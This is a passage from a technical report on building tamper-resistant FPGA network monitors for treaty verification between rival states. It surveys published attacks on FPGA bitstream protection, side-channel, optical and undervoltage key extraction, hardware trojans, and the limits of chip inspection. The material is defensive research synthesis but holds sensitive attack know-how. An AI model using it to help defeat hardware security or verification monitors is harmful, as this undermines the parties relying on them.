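The US Defense Department faces a similar problem whenever it buys commercial FPGAs for weapons. The National Security Agency (NSA) describes an approach in *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) that starts from three levels of assurance. Under this approach, a programme chooses its level by how much harm would result if the system failed or an adversary subverted it, and then by how critical the chip is to that system. The level determines which attacks the programme must guard against.

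| Level | Consequence of failure | Access the attacker needs | Attacker's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reduced capability, but essential functions remain | One readily available point | Up to about 6 person-years |
| 2 | Grave, but backups can take over | One difficult point, or several available ones | Up to 50 person-years |
| 3 | Extremely grave, possibly a threat to the government's existence | Several difficult points | A national priority programme |

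Each level also covers the attacks listed for the levels below it. The NSA also ranks attacks by how well the adversary can aim them. It requires protection against *blind attacks* only at level 3. These attacks hit many devices, with effects that are hard to predict or control. Trimberger argues, in effect, that an FPGA forces the foundry to attack blindly. A treaty monitor would probably need level 3 protection, since its opponent is a state that may treat the attack as a national priority.

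The level 3 guide for FPGAs, NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2023), lists ten threats, including counterfeit chips, swapped configuration files and compromised design software. It assumes that at least one insider with a security clearance is working for the adversary, so many of its measures use independent teams to check each other. The NSA advises programmes to buy from varied sources, which makes it harder for an adversary to target them. The threat closest to the ProASIC3 case is an adversary who modifies an FPGA family while the vendor is designing it. The only measure listed for that threat is to contact the Joint Federated Assurance Center, the Defense Department's specialists in hardware assurance. The guide warns that it is not always possible to remove a threat completely.

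Rivals couldn't simply adopt this system. It relies on cleared American staff and vendors the department has authorised, and under its criteria any foreign-owned company in the supply chain is a readily available point of access. A Chinese inspector applying the same criteria would have to treat an American vendor the same way.

The public guidance favours FPGAs in one respect, since it covers them at more levels than fixed custom chips. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* lists FPGA guides for all three levels, which the agency completed in 2023. Its first best-practice guide for fixed custom chips appeared in August 2026 and covers only level 1.

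### Who makes FPGAs

The largest FPGA makers, AMD and Altera, are American, as are Lattice and Microchip. AMD entered the market by buying Xilinx in 2022, and Intel sold a majority stake in Altera to the investment firm Silver Lake in 2025. China has several makers, including Gowin, Anlogic, Pango and Fudan Microelectronics, though their chips have generally trailed the best American ones in size and speed. Europe has smaller firms such as NanoXplore in France and Cologne Chip in Germany.

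The foundry's location matters as well as the vendor's nationality. Mal-Sarkar and colleagues noted in 2016 that most FPGA vendors own no factories and rely on foundries abroad, and TSMC still makes AMD's most advanced FPGAs in Taiwan. An American FPGA may therefore come from a vendor that Beijing distrusts and a foundry on an island that Beijing claims. Washington would have similar reasons to distrust a Chinese FPGA. A French or German chip would come from neither rival, but its vendor would be in a country allied with the United States, and both sides would still have to take its closed design on trust.

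## Loading the design: FPGA configuration files and the attacks on them

An FPGA becomes a monitor only when it loads a bitstream, its configuration file. A party that can load its own bitstream can rig the monitor without altering the silicon. Both sides therefore need to know that the file contains the design they agreed on and that the chip will load no other. They can check much of the file themselves, but blocking other files depends on circuits that the vendor built into the chip, and researchers have found ways around several of those circuits.

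### From source code to bitstream

Engineers describe an FPGA circuit in source code that looks like a computer program. A *synthesis* tool turns the code into a *netlist*, a list of lookup tables, flip-flops and other elements with the connections between them. *Placement* gives each element a position on the chip, and *routing* chooses the wires that join them. A final tool writes the result as a bitstream.

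Both sides can read the monitor's source code, which should be fairly short because the monitor mainly has to collect packets, hash them in groups and send out the hashes. But designers of fast network circuits often use ready-made blocks for the network interface, and the parties can't read a block's source if the vendor keeps it secret.

They can also prove properties of the code. Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs tried, a *formal proof* covers every possible input. The verifier would want a proof that every packet goes into a hash. The prover would want a proof that nothing except the agreed hashes affects what the monitor sends or when.

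A proof about source code holds for the finished circuit only if the tools translate the code faithfully. *Equivalence checking*, which compares the logic of the netlist with that of the source, can confirm this for synthesis. But some properties depend on the physical layout. *Masking*, which splits secret values into random parts so that a chip's power use does not reveal them, is provably secure in well-established formal models. Yet *Coupling Leakage in Theory and Practice* (Müller, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) reports security flaws in masked FPGA circuits after placement and routing.

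Each side can then build the bitstream on its own computers and compare hashes, which software developers call a *reproducible build*. Placement tools search for a good layout from a random starting point, so both sides have to use the same starting point, tool version and settings, and keep details such as the date out of the file. Matching hashes show that neither side has added anything to its copy of the file. The two sides could check the random placements that Huang recommends in the same way, by choosing a random starting point together, building the file separately and comparing hashes.

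Even if everyone's files match, the tool could have inserted the same trojan in all of them. The obvious remedy is to use a second, independent tool. Open-source tools can turn a design into a bitstream for some smaller FPGAs, including several from Lattice, and volunteers have documented most of the bitstream format of Xilinx's 7-Series. But the fastest 7-Series transceivers handle about 28 Gb/s, while a 400 Gb/s link usually has lanes of 50 or 100 Gb/s. Designers who need chips that fast still depend largely on the vendor's software.

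The parties could instead translate the bitstream back into a netlist and compare that with the source. *SoK* (2026), a review of two decades of hardware reverse engineering, describes this as recovering the logic elements and then the wiring between them. The regular layout of an FPGA helps, because a pattern found for one element often applies across the chip. The result can still be ambiguous, because an unused component may look the same as one in its default setting. Puschner and colleagues translated 7-Series files using the public documentation, and the resulting netlist covered the most important elements but was incomplete.

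Another approach is to screen the file for signs of a trojan. *Hardware-Accelerated Line-Rate Bitstream Screening for Secure FPGA Reconfiguration* (2026) describes a machine-learning system that does this on a small board without source code or vendor tools. It took 16.4 seconds per file, and 92% of that time went to preparing the data. Such screening is meant for cloud providers, who receive files they have never seen. The parties to an agreement know which file to expect, so they can compare hashes, which is a stricter test.

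| Step | What each side can check | What it still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Read it and prove properties of it | That the proofs cover the right properties |
| Synthesis | Compare the netlist's logic with the source | The comparison tool |
| Placement and routing | Rebuild the file and compare hashes | The vendor's tool, which both sides use |
| Finished bitstream | Translate it back into a netlist | Documentation that is weakest for fast chips |
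| Loading | Confirm which keys and settings the chip holds | The vendor's configuration circuit |

None of these comparisons covers a design that changes itself later. Many FPGAs have an internal port through which a running circuit can load new configuration data. Puschner and colleagues cite work by Albartus and others that used this port to hide a trojan in a design that looked harmless. Reviewers of a monitor's source code would have to make sure the design never uses the port.

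### How the chip decides what to load

Most FPGAs lose their configuration when powered off and reload it at every start from a separate memory chip. Anyone who can open the case can often read that memory or replace its contents. Vendors therefore offer *encryption*, which hides the design, and *authentication*, which makes the FPGA reject files that the right party has not approved.

Authentication can use a secret key shared between the chip and whoever prepares the files. This works badly for rivals, because either of them could approve a design alone if it knew the key. With a digital signature, the chip needs only a public key, and the private signing key can stay away from the chip. AMD's UltraScale and UltraScale+ chips support both methods. They store the secret encryption key in one-time-programmable fuses or in a small battery-backed memory, and the fuses also hold a hash of the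 public key. Other fuses can make the chip reject any file that lacks encryption or a signature.

An attacker may need to change only a small part of an FPGA's bitstream. Some Cisco routers used an FPGA as their trust anchor, to check that they started with genuine software. In 2019, Kataria and colleagues defeated this check by altering the FPGA's bitstream. According to Puschner and colleagues, Kataria's team had to understand and change only the part of the file that configures the chip's pins. The attack first required administrator rights on the router, and Cisco issued updates. On a monitor, access to the memory chip would take the place of those rights, and the prover could get it by opening the case.

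Puschner and colleagues also showed that larger changes no longer require a full understanding of the design. They added circuits to finished 7-Series bitstreams for OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, one of which made the chip send out its secret key. They assumed an attacker could get past the bitstream protection, and recommended using FPGAs as trust anchors only where bitstream manipulation can be reliably ruled out.

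### Flaws that no update can fix

*The Unpatchable Silicon* (Ender, Moradi and Paar, 2020) broke the bitstream protection of the whole Xilinx 7-Series. The attack requires only access to a configuration port, such as the one engineers use for debugging, and it needs no sophisticated equipment. It may work remotely if a networked controller is connected to that port. The chip itself decrypted the bitstream, and recovering the complete design of one mid-sized model took 3 hours and 42 minutes.

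Once the researchers could decrypt configuration files and create encrypted ones, they could also make files that passed the chip's authenticity check. The key for that check was in the encrypted part of the file, and the chip did not verify the key.

The researchers reported the flaw to Xilinx on 24 September 2019, and the company confirmed the next day that it could not fix it without changing the silicon. The logic that reads a bitstream has to work before any bitstream is loaded, so Xilinx had built it as fixed circuitry. The 7-Series then accounted for about 35% of Xilinx's revenue, and FPGAs can stay in service for decades. Researchers have since demonstrated the attack on the Zynq-7000, a related chip with built-in processors that Xilinx had described as resistant.

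Ender, Moradi and Paar reported that the newer UltraScale chips were not affected, but Ender, Hahn and colleagues (2024) described a different flaw in those chips in *JustSTART*. They sent UltraScale+ chips large numbers of slightly altered files and watched for unexpected behaviour. One series of 32,768 files took 17 hours, and two files started the chip despite having invalid signatures. An attacker who can replace the stored file or reach a configuration port can therefore load any unencrypted design, even onto a chip whose fuses are set to require a signature. This flaw is also in the hardware, and Xilinx acknowledged it within a day.

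Requiring encryption as well as a signature blocks the attack, because the flaw does not bypass decryption. AMD's *Design Advisory for UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Series* (2024) tells customers to set the fuse that enforces encryption. It adds that the encryption key needs no special handling if the design isn't secret.

That advice matters for a treaty monitor, whose designers would have good reason to use signatures alone, since both sides will have read the design and there is nothing to hide. Ender and colleagues point out that this is a legitimate choice for open-source designs, and that US defence guidance from 2022 recommended only authentication against swapped bitstreams. But using signatures without encryption was the vulnerable setting on these chips, so the parties would have to encrypt the design even though it is public. They could both know the key, and would rely on the signature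 to keep out other designs.

The researchers found other behaviour that AMD had not documented. The configuration circuit has room for 32 registers, and the public manuals describe 20. Writing certain values to one of the undocumented registers made the chip stop responding until somebody cut the power, and some values marked a stored key for deletion. A monitor that a prover can disable this way is less dangerous than one it can reprogram, but the verifier would have to decide whether the failure was an accident.

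### Reading secrets out of a chip

Other attacks extract secrets by measuring the chip. In 2011, Moradi and colleagues recovered Xilinx bitstream keys from variations in power use, and a similar attack worked on Altera's chips in 2014. Both attacks required electrical measurements on the device, often after changes to the circuit board. In *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing* (2017), Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues read the decrypted bitstream of a 7-Series chip as it crossed an internal connection. They observed the transistors from the back of the chip using infrared light, which passes through silicon. Largely the same team later used laser heating to read a key from battery-backed memory.

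Two optical attacks on the 7-Series followed in 2026. The first, covered in AMD's February notice *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (2026), targets a function that repeatedly re-reads the configuration to catch errors. *Leakback CRC* describes how an attack on this function recovered the full netlist of an encrypted design, though not the data the circuit was processing. The second, covered in AMD's September notice *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* (2026), recovered design data as it passed through the internal port. AMD considers both attacks outside what the 7-Series was designed to withstand. In the September notice, AMD advises customers to assume that the chip's secrecy guarantees don't hold against someone who physically possesses it, and suggests tamper-evident enclosures where the risk is high.

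Data inside a running design is harder to protect, because it changes constantly and the designer, not the vendor, has to guard it. Many secure chips have sensors that erase secrets when someone tampers with the voltage or the clock signal that paces the circuit. *Chypnosis* (Mitard, Monfared and colleagues, 2025) showed that dropping the supply voltage very quickly can stop a 7-Series chip before its sensors respond. The registers keep their contents, and the researchers read secret bits from them with a laser microscope and, on another board, with radio-frequency measurements. An attacker needs physical access, control of the power supply and usually an identical chip to practise on.

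In *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs*, AMD says it believes two 7-Series lines are affected. In December 2025 it was still investigating its UltraScale, UltraScale+ and Versal chips. It recommended a clock monitor that erases data without waiting for the clock, but did not claim to have confirmed that this works.

Microchip's *PSIRT-118* (2025) recommends the same defence for the PolarFire SoC, a chip that combines an FPGA with processors. Microchip considers theft of the chip's bitstream keys extremely unlikely, because the chip derives them in several stages from tiny manufacturing differences, and programming is rare and usually happens in a trusted location. To program a monitor, the parties would have to set up such a location and watch it together.

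A year later, *Chypothermia* (Dana, Butler and colleagues, 2026) showed that cooling the chip can defeat the recommended defence. The team cooled a 7-Series chip to a temperature that its alarm still allowed and repeated the voltage drop. The sensor had caught the attack at room temperature, but now it reacted too slowly to stop the key from staying in the chip's registers. Laboratories can often rent the microscope needed to read the registers for a few hundred dollars an hour, a trivial sum for a state. With much stronger cooling, the researchers also disabled sensors on an UltraScale+ chip and a PolarFire SoC. They then built a version of the sensor that heats itself, and this version worked. They informed AMD and Microchip in June 2026.

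Ageing is a separate problem for a monitor that has to run for years. In *NonSense*, Cetin, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026) ran a 7-Series chip hot and above its normal voltage for 535 hours to speed up wear. One type of sensor drifted by 2.6% and another by 44%, mostly in the first 100 hours. The chip's own temperature sensor gave only invalid readings from 36 hours onwards, and no alarm went off. The researchers did not test whether an attacker could exploit the drift. The results suggest that inspectors would have to recalibrate a monitor's sensors during its service life, and each recalibration would give somebody access to the device.

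### Which chip families still stand

| Chip family | Loading an unapproved design | Reading secrets from the running chip |
|---|---|---|
| AMD 7-Series | Possible through a configuration port, with no fix | Demonstrated in the laboratory |
| AMD UltraScale and UltraScale+ | Possible if the chip requires only signatures; enforcing encryption too blocks the attack | Cooling disabled sensors on one model; AMD was investigating others |
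| AMD Versal | AMD reported a firmware flaw that threatens integrity | AMD was investigating |
| Microchip PolarFire SoC | No break reported in the work above | The voltage attack and cooling defeat its sensors |

The Versal flaw was in loading software that failed to check whether a processor was allowed to access the memory it named in a command. AMD's *Versal Adaptive SoC* rates the flaw as medium severity. Versal does part of the loading in firmware, which AMD can correct more easily than silicon but which adds to the trusted computing base.

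The table leaves out Altera's current chips, Lattice's chips and those of all the Chinese makers because these attacks did not target them. Their absence is only weak evidence that they are safer. Xilinx held about half the market in 2020 and its formats are the best documented, so researchers have had the most reason to study its chips. Ender and colleagues expect that their method would also work on other vendors' chips.

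Going by the published record, a monitor's designers should avoid the 7-Series, even though it is the family whose bitstreams outsiders can read best. An UltraScale+ chip with both protections enforced is a more defensible choice, but the parties would then depend on the vendor's tools and a much less documented format.

### What a public design changes

Vendors built encryption mainly to protect customers' designs from copying. A monitor's design has no commercial secrets, and both sides already have the source code. The two optical attacks of 2026 recover designs, so an attacker would learn only what was already published under the agreement.

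Either side could also do serious harm if it could load its own design, because it could then use the monitor against the other, as a dishonest builder could. The verifier might be able to load one during a maintenance visit.

The signing key that proves a monitor's identity must also stay secret, because the verifier is at the far end of a fibre and can't see which device is sending the hashes. A prover that extracted the key could connect a different device, sign hashes of whatever traffic it chose to show, and leave the real monitor running for visitors to see. Since the bitstream is public, it can't contain the key, so each monitor has to generate its own or receive it separately. Giving each monitor a different key limits the damage from one theft. The monitor could also replace its key regularly and erase the old one, so that a thief could not forge records from before the theft. Keys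 built into GPUs raise the same problem.

The prover has the monitor in its own building and can practise on identical chips. But the laboratory versions of the voltage attack involved changes to the circuit board, which an inspector would have a fair chance of noticing. That helps against a covert adversary, provided the inspector sees the board before the prover can restore or replace it.

The prover's traffic passes through the monitor's registers too, so the prover may object to inspectors taking a used monitor away. Dana and colleagues mention earlier work that reconstructed data from the wear it had left in a chip's transistors. The prover might insist on destroying every used chip on site, and the verifier then couldn't examine the chips that recorded its evidence.

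Many FPGAs have a readback function for debugging, which returns the loaded design so that engineers can compare it with the original file. Leaving readback enabled would let the verifier check the configuration at any time, but readback can also return the contents of registers, including the signing key and pieces of the prover's traffic. It also relies on the vendor's configuration circuit, so a chip with a sabotaged configuration circuit could return the agreed file while running a different design.

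### A network card and a proposal for dual approval

The closest existing device to a trusted monitor may be TNIC, a network card that Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues (2025) built on commercial FPGA cards. It is meant for cloud systems in which some computers may send false information to others. The FPGA computes a 64-byte code from each message, the card's number, a secret key and a counter that rises by one each time, then attaches the code to the message. The receiving card rejects a message with a wrong code or an unexpected count. A compromised computer therefore can't send conflicting versions of a message to different recipients or omit a message unnoticed. With a counter like this, a verifier could tell if hashes were missing.

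Giantsidi and colleagues measured three to five times less delay with the circuit than with software running in the trusted execution environments of ordinary processors. The part of the circuit that has to be trustworthy is also much smaller than the trusted code in those environments. They count 19 megabytes of it in Intel's TDX, a leading example.

The TNIC paper uses an automated prover to show that a card passes the start-up check only in a valid state, and that the cards accept only genuine messages, once each and in order. The proofs cover the protocol, not the circuit that implements it or the tools that compiled it. TNIC also relies on assumptions that rivals would dispute, including that the manufacturer, the supply chain and the chip's package are trustworthy, and that a trusted company compiled the design with trustworthy tools. The manufacturer burns a secret key into each card,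 and the design company then checks the card remotely and sends it the bitstream. The cards also share secret keys, so anyone who obtained one could forge messages from either end of the connection. Rivals would need digital signatures instead of shared keys.

In *A Tenant Side Compilation Solution for Cloud FPGA Deployment* (2023), Panoff, Ahmed and colleagues address a dispute more like one between parties to a treaty. A cloud provider rents out FPGAs and wants to be sure that customers' designs contain no harmful circuits, but the customers don't want the provider to see or alter their designs. Under the proposal, the customer compiles the design on its own computer, using a small program from the provider that also checks the design against a list of rules. The program combines the check's result with a hash of the bitstream, so that the provider can recover the correct hash only if the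 result is what it expected. A security module on the FPGA decrypts the bitstream with that hash, computes the hash again and loads the design only if the two match. Neither side can then change the bitstream without the other's agreement.

This scheme has not been built, and its timings are estimates. It needs security modules both in the customer's computer and on the FPGA, and both must resist physical measurement. All parties must trust a common authority that certifies keys, and the rules must be able to detect harmful circuits. The two sides of a treaty could drop some of these requirements, because neither has to hide the design from the other. Each could build the bitstream itself and sign it if the hashes matched. They would still need the module that checks the approvals, which would still be the vendor's fixed circuitry.

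### Who may change the design

Someone will eventually find a mistake in the monitor's design, and the parties will have to load a new one. If one side could approve updates alone, it could replace the agreed design whenever it liked, so both should have to sign each update. The UltraScale chips store the hash of one public key, but the two sides could use existing cryptographic methods to split the matching private key so that both must take part in each signature. The chip would check the result like any ordinary signature.

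Requiring both signatures also lets each side block updates. A prover that had found a flaw in the monitor would have a reason to delay the repair, and could present the delay as caution about the new code. The agreement could set a deadline for objections and let the verifier treat the monitor's records as unreliable after that. An old design with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the chip needs a way to refuse versions older than the current one. Otherwise, the parties have to change the signing key and replace the chips.

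A stricter agreement could rule out updates and have inspectors swap the whole device when the design changes. That removes a route for attacks and makes every change visible, but it slows urgent repairs. The better choice depends on how often the design needs to change, and cryptography may require some unplanned changes.

Widely used cryptographic algorithms have failed before. In 2017, researchers from Google and CWI, a Dutch institute, produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, which a hash function is supposed to make infeasible. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break RSA and the other common signature methods, and in 2024 NIST published standards for algorithms designed to resist one. A monitor's designers cannot be sure which algorithm will fail next, so they should make as many of them as possible replaceable.

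An FPGA is well suited to this for everything in the loadable design. The parties can replace the hash function that fingerprints the traffic, or the signature method for the monitor's reports, by loading a new bitstream, whereas a fixed chip would need a new production run. The monitor could also compute two unrelated hashes of everything, so that old records would still be useful if one function failed. There is likely to be room for both, since hashing a fast link takes up only a small part of a mid-range FPGA.

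The chip's own check on bitstreams can't change in this way. UltraScale chips verify RSA signatures in fixed circuitry, so if somebody learned to forge those signatures, the parties would have to replace the chips. Designers can move later steps into the loadable part by having a small first design check the main one with a newer algorithm. That would help against a weakness in the cryptography of the later steps, but the chip would still accept the first design based on an RSA signature.

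## Hardware trojans and what inspection of finished chips can find

Every check on a monitor's bitstream assumes that the chip loading it matches the vendor's design. A hardware trojan could defeat those checks, and no update would remove it, so each side would want to inspect the finished chips. Researchers have measured fairly well what such inspection finds, but mostly on chips smaller or older than the FPGAs a monitor would need.

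Nobody has publicly confirmed a foundry trojan in a chip on sale. *Cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains*, from the European computing research network HiPEAC, describes practical cases as "not conclusively documented". The ProASIC3 dispute concerned a function that came from the vendor. Most of what engineers know about trojans comes from examples that researchers built themselves, some in real chips and some only in simulation.

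### What a trojan changes

Designers assemble most digital chips from a library of *standard cells*, groups of transistors that each perform a simple function such as computing AND or holding one bit. They fill the gaps with filler cells, which do nothing. The simplest trojan replaces some filler cells with working ones. It usually has a trigger, which responds to some rare condition, and a payload, which then leaks a secret or disables the chip. Perez and Pagliarini demonstrated such a trojan in silicon in *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts* (2023) by adding it to a finished layout and testing the manufactured chip.

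An analogue trigger can be much smaller than a digital one. In 2016, Yang, Hicks and colleagues described A2, a trojan that slowly builds up electric charge during certain activity and acts when it has collected enough. It can be as small as a single logic gate. It worked when they tested it in a manufactured processor, and ordinary benchmark programs did not set it off. *T-TER* (2019) proposes a defence in which designers route extra wires around a chip's most sensitive signals, so that inserting an A2 trojan would leave evidence of tampering. Only the chip's designer can add those wires, so the vendor would have to add them to the fixed parts of an FPGA.

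Other trojans add no circuitry. Manufacturers mix small amounts of other elements into silicon, a step called *doping*, to control how each transistor conducts. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013), in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, changed the doping of some transistors in a design without altering any wire or outline. One of their targets was a random number generator derived from Intel's. Its output still passed standard tests for randomness, but an attacker could have predicted it. They worked with designs and simulations and did not make a chip.

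An attacker can also replace one standard cell with another that looks the same. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (March 2026), Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues replaced three cells in one version of a small open-source processor and two in another, which removed the check that keeps ordinary programs out of protected memory. The replacements needed no new wiring. The team completed and simulated both layouts but did not manufacture either. This trojan is always active, so a program that tried a forbidden operation would expose it. A dormant version would need a trigger and considerably more replaced cells.

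### Inspection that leaves the chip working

Manufacturers test every chip by feeding it known inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. This finds faults well but often misses trojans, because a trojan with a rare trigger behaves normally until the trigger occurs. Trying every value of a single 64-bit input, at a billion values a second, would take about 585 years. A chip in a monitor also receives its traffic from the prover, who may know the trigger and could send it.

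A dormant trojan may still draw some current. *Side-channel comparison* looks for that extra current in the chip's power use or electromagnetic field, usually by comparing the chip with one that inspectors know to be clean. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Ashok, Turner and colleagues, 2022) compares three instruments for this. A power measurement gives one reading for the whole chip, so it can't locate the extra current. An electromagnetic probe can separate points about 60 micrometres apart but must measure them one at a time. The paper's own instrument, a quantum diamond microscope, images an area nearly four millimetres square at once. It uses a thin diamond, placed on the opened chip, that glows under green light. The glow changes with the magnetic field of the currents below.

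Researchers tested the microscope on a small 7-Series FPGA, using extra circuits loaded with the design as stand-ins for trojans. A neural network reduced each image to a few numbers, and a second program sorted the images into groups without labels showing which ones contained a trojan. The grouping was right for 87% of images when the trojans were large. When the set included small trojans, it was right for 77% and missed more than a third of the images with a trojan.

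The smallest trigger Ashok and colleagues could detect took up 0.5% of the logic. If the same threshold held on a chip with a million cells, a trigger would need about 5,000 cells to be detected, but Dorschel and colleagues defeated a processor's protection with two cells. Ashok and colleagues did not study analogue or doping trojans.

Infrared light passes through silicon, so a camera can photograph a chip's circuit through its back without damaging it, provided the package leaves that side exposed. Huang has developed such a method for chips already in their packages. The light has a wavelength of about a micrometre, while a modern transistor is tens of nanometres across, and *Researchers Spot Silicon-Level Hardware Trojans in Chips* notes that the method can't examine individual cells. The method could expose a substitute chip or a large added block. Dorschel and colleagues mention proposals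 to build optical markers into standard cells so that inspectors could tell the cells apart in infrared images, but cell library makers would have to adopt the markers.

*Laser logic-state imaging* gets more information from the same kind of light. Inspectors stop the chip's clock, make its supply voltage oscillate slightly and scan the back of the silicon with an infrared beam. Transistors that are on reflect the beam differently from those that are off, so the image shows the circuit's state while the clock is stopped. A trojan can therefore appear in the image even when it is inactive.

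Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik (2021), in *Trojan Awakener*, tried this on two Xilinx FPGAs, a 7-Series and an UltraScale, and on a PolarFire SoC from Microchip. Their beam was about a micrometre wide, too coarse to show the shape of a transistor, but subtracting one image from another revealed small changes to the contents of a single lookup table and changes in the wiring between cells. They also detected two standard test trojans, one of which consisted of six extra gates.

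Laser imaging could help a verifier check which design an FPGA is running. Dissection can't show this, because two FPGAs with different designs loaded are physically identical. The readback function can, but only if the configuration circuit reports the design correctly. A laser image depends only on the transistors and the microscope. Each side could load the agreed bitstream onto its own chip, take a reference image and compare it with an image of a suspect monitor.

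There are several obstacles to doing so in practice:

- The researchers disabled voltage regulators and removed capacitors from the circuit boards. They got the lid off the PolarFire chip with a knife, after cooling it in a household freezer.
- The oscillating voltage would probably set off the alarms that protect a monitor against the voltage attacks described earlier, so the inspectors would have to switch the alarms off first.
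- Like readback, the images would expose whatever the registers hold. Restarting the monitor before the inspection might clear the prover's traffic. It would also put the chip in the same state as the reference, which the comparison requires.
- A trojan that the foundry put into every chip of the model would appear in both images and cancel out.

Krachenfels and colleagues argue that the method should also reveal A2-style and doping trojans in fixed chips, because capacitors and doping both affect how silicon reflects light. They had no such chips to test.

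X-rays pass through the whole chip, including its metal, and a computer can combine images from many angles into a three-dimensional model. According to Dorschel and colleagues, these methods either need a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays, or offer limited resolution. In 2019, Holler and colleagues used a synchrotron to image a chip made with a 16-nanometre process (a smaller number in a process's name means smaller transistors) at a resolution of about 19 nanometres. They had to thin the chip first, and the sharp image covered only a tiny part of it. The United States and China both operate synchrotrons, so each could in principle examine its own samples.

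### Taking chips apart

The best-documented method, *delayering*, destroys the chip. Technicians etch or grind away one layer after another and photograph each with a scanning electron microscope, which can show details a few nanometres across. Inspectors who only want to check the standard cells, which all lie in the lowest layer, can take a shortcut by removing the silicon from the back and photographing that layer alone.

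In 2023, Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, measured how well the shortcut works. They used four chips that Moos had designed during doctoral research, each from a different manufacturing generation, along with the design files. Nobody can add cells to a finished chip, so the red team altered the design files instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* explains. The team made ten changes at random positions in each file. In four places the chip then appeared to contain a working cell where the file showed filler, and in six places it appeared to contain the wrong cell.

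The blue team had to find the differences without knowing where they were. It milled open the packages, etched away the silicon and took thousands of pictures of each chip, 4,225 of them for the 65-nanometre one. Software stitched the pictures together, lined them up with the design file and cut out every cell. Working cells contain *vias*, small vertical metal contacts that show up as bright dots. Filler cells have none, so dots in a supposed filler cell meant that something had been added. To find cells that had been replaced, the software compared each working cell with a sample of the type named in the file.

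| Process | Cells examined | Area (mm²) | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The software needed another two to five hours per chip. Altogether the blue team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells and raised 517 false alarms, few enough for a person to check by eye. At 28 nanometres, a single speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. Dust and debris obscured 161 cells and caused some of the false alarms.

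All three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. This is a poor sign for a treaty monitor, because AMD makes its UltraScale+ chips, the more defensible family judging by published bitstream attacks, in a 16-nanometre process, finer than any the study covered. Becker, a member of the team, suggested that a clean room and a microscope designed for photographing chips would raise the detection rate.

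### Cells that look alike

Better images would help only if poor images caused the misses, so Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the published images to check. They described each type of cell by the positions of its vias. To remove noise, they aligned 50 examples of each type and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them. They treated a cell as suspicious if another type fitted it better than the type named in the design file.

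This method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the original study had missed. On the 28-nanometre chip, it also cut false alarms about replaced cells from 343 to 91. On the 65-nanometre chip, where bright flaws in the images look like vias, false alarms rose from 6 to more than 5,000. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods together because the methods fail for different reasons.

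But the re-analysis also found pairs of cells with different functions and exactly the same pattern of vias, which sharper pictures of the same kind would not separate. The 28-nanometre library had five such pairs, the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one each, and the 65-nanometre library had none. In nearly every pair, one cell gives the opposite output of the other. The average similarity between cells of the same width (where 1 means identical) was 0.5 at 28 nanometres and between 0.35 and 0.37 in the older processes. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in finer processes, although they had only one library at 28 nanometres.

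Designers who know about the problem can avoid it with little extra area or power. When Dorschel and colleagues produced the 28-nanometre processor again without the nine cell types in the indistinguishable pairs, its area grew by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would then stand out. Two states that commissioned a custom chip could insist on banning these cells, but buyers of an FPGA have to rely on the vendor to have done so.

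Their study assumes an attacker who only swaps cells from the normal library, such as a single employee with access to the files. They write that "no practical defenses are feasible" against a foundry that can do anything. A government that controls a foundry is closer to the second case, and it could alter the doping, which the images in this dataset don't show.

Altered doping can be detected, however. In 2014, a year after Becker and colleagues published their trojan, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues examined a chip that used altered doping to conceal its design. In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, they report that an electron microscope could distinguish the doping types once they had removed the layers above the transistors' contacts. Photographing the contact layer can take up to 16 times as many images as photographing a metal layer. Dorschel and colleagues expect uniformly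 good images of it across an entire chip to be costly and difficult to obtain, and suggest them only where a design needs extra assurance.

### How long a whole chip would take

The four test chips were tiny. At the speed of the 28-nanometre study, one square millimetre takes about 37 hours, so a chip of 100 square millimetres, a plausible size for a mid-range FPGA, would take

$$37.4 \times 100 \approx 3{,}740 \text{ hours,}$$

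or about five months on one microscope. That covers only the lowest layer, and a trojan that consisted of changed wiring higher up would not appear there.

Baker and colleagues propose three ways to speed up full delayering, all by working in parallel. Inspectors could take as many copies of the chip as it has layers, strip each copy down to a different layer and photograph them all at once. They could photograph several copies of the same layer side by side, which they need to do anyway to average out noise. They could also divide each layer among many electron beams. Machines that write the masks for chipmaking already use 260,000 beams each, though they aren't designed for inspection. All three are expensive, and Baker and colleagues point out that they also require more equipment and use up more chips.

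Another option is to scan only the parts that matter most. If an FPGA's configuration controller occupied two square millimetres, one microscope could scan its lowest layer in about three days. This fits Trimberger's argument that engineers can verify the security features completely. A partial scan would not rule out a trojan elsewhere on the chip, such as in the transceivers that receive the prover's traffic.

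| Method | Finest detail | Time | Does the chip survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical tests | No image | Short | Yes |
| Power comparison | No image | Short | Yes |
| Electromagnetic probe | About 60 µm | One point at a time | Yes |
| Magnetic imaging with diamond | 5–10 µm | 1–5 minutes per image | Yes, but only after opening the package |
| Infrared photography | About 1 µm | Short | Yes |
| Laser logic-state imaging | Beam of about 1 µm | Roughly 35–85 minutes per million pixels | Yes, but the circuit board needs changes |
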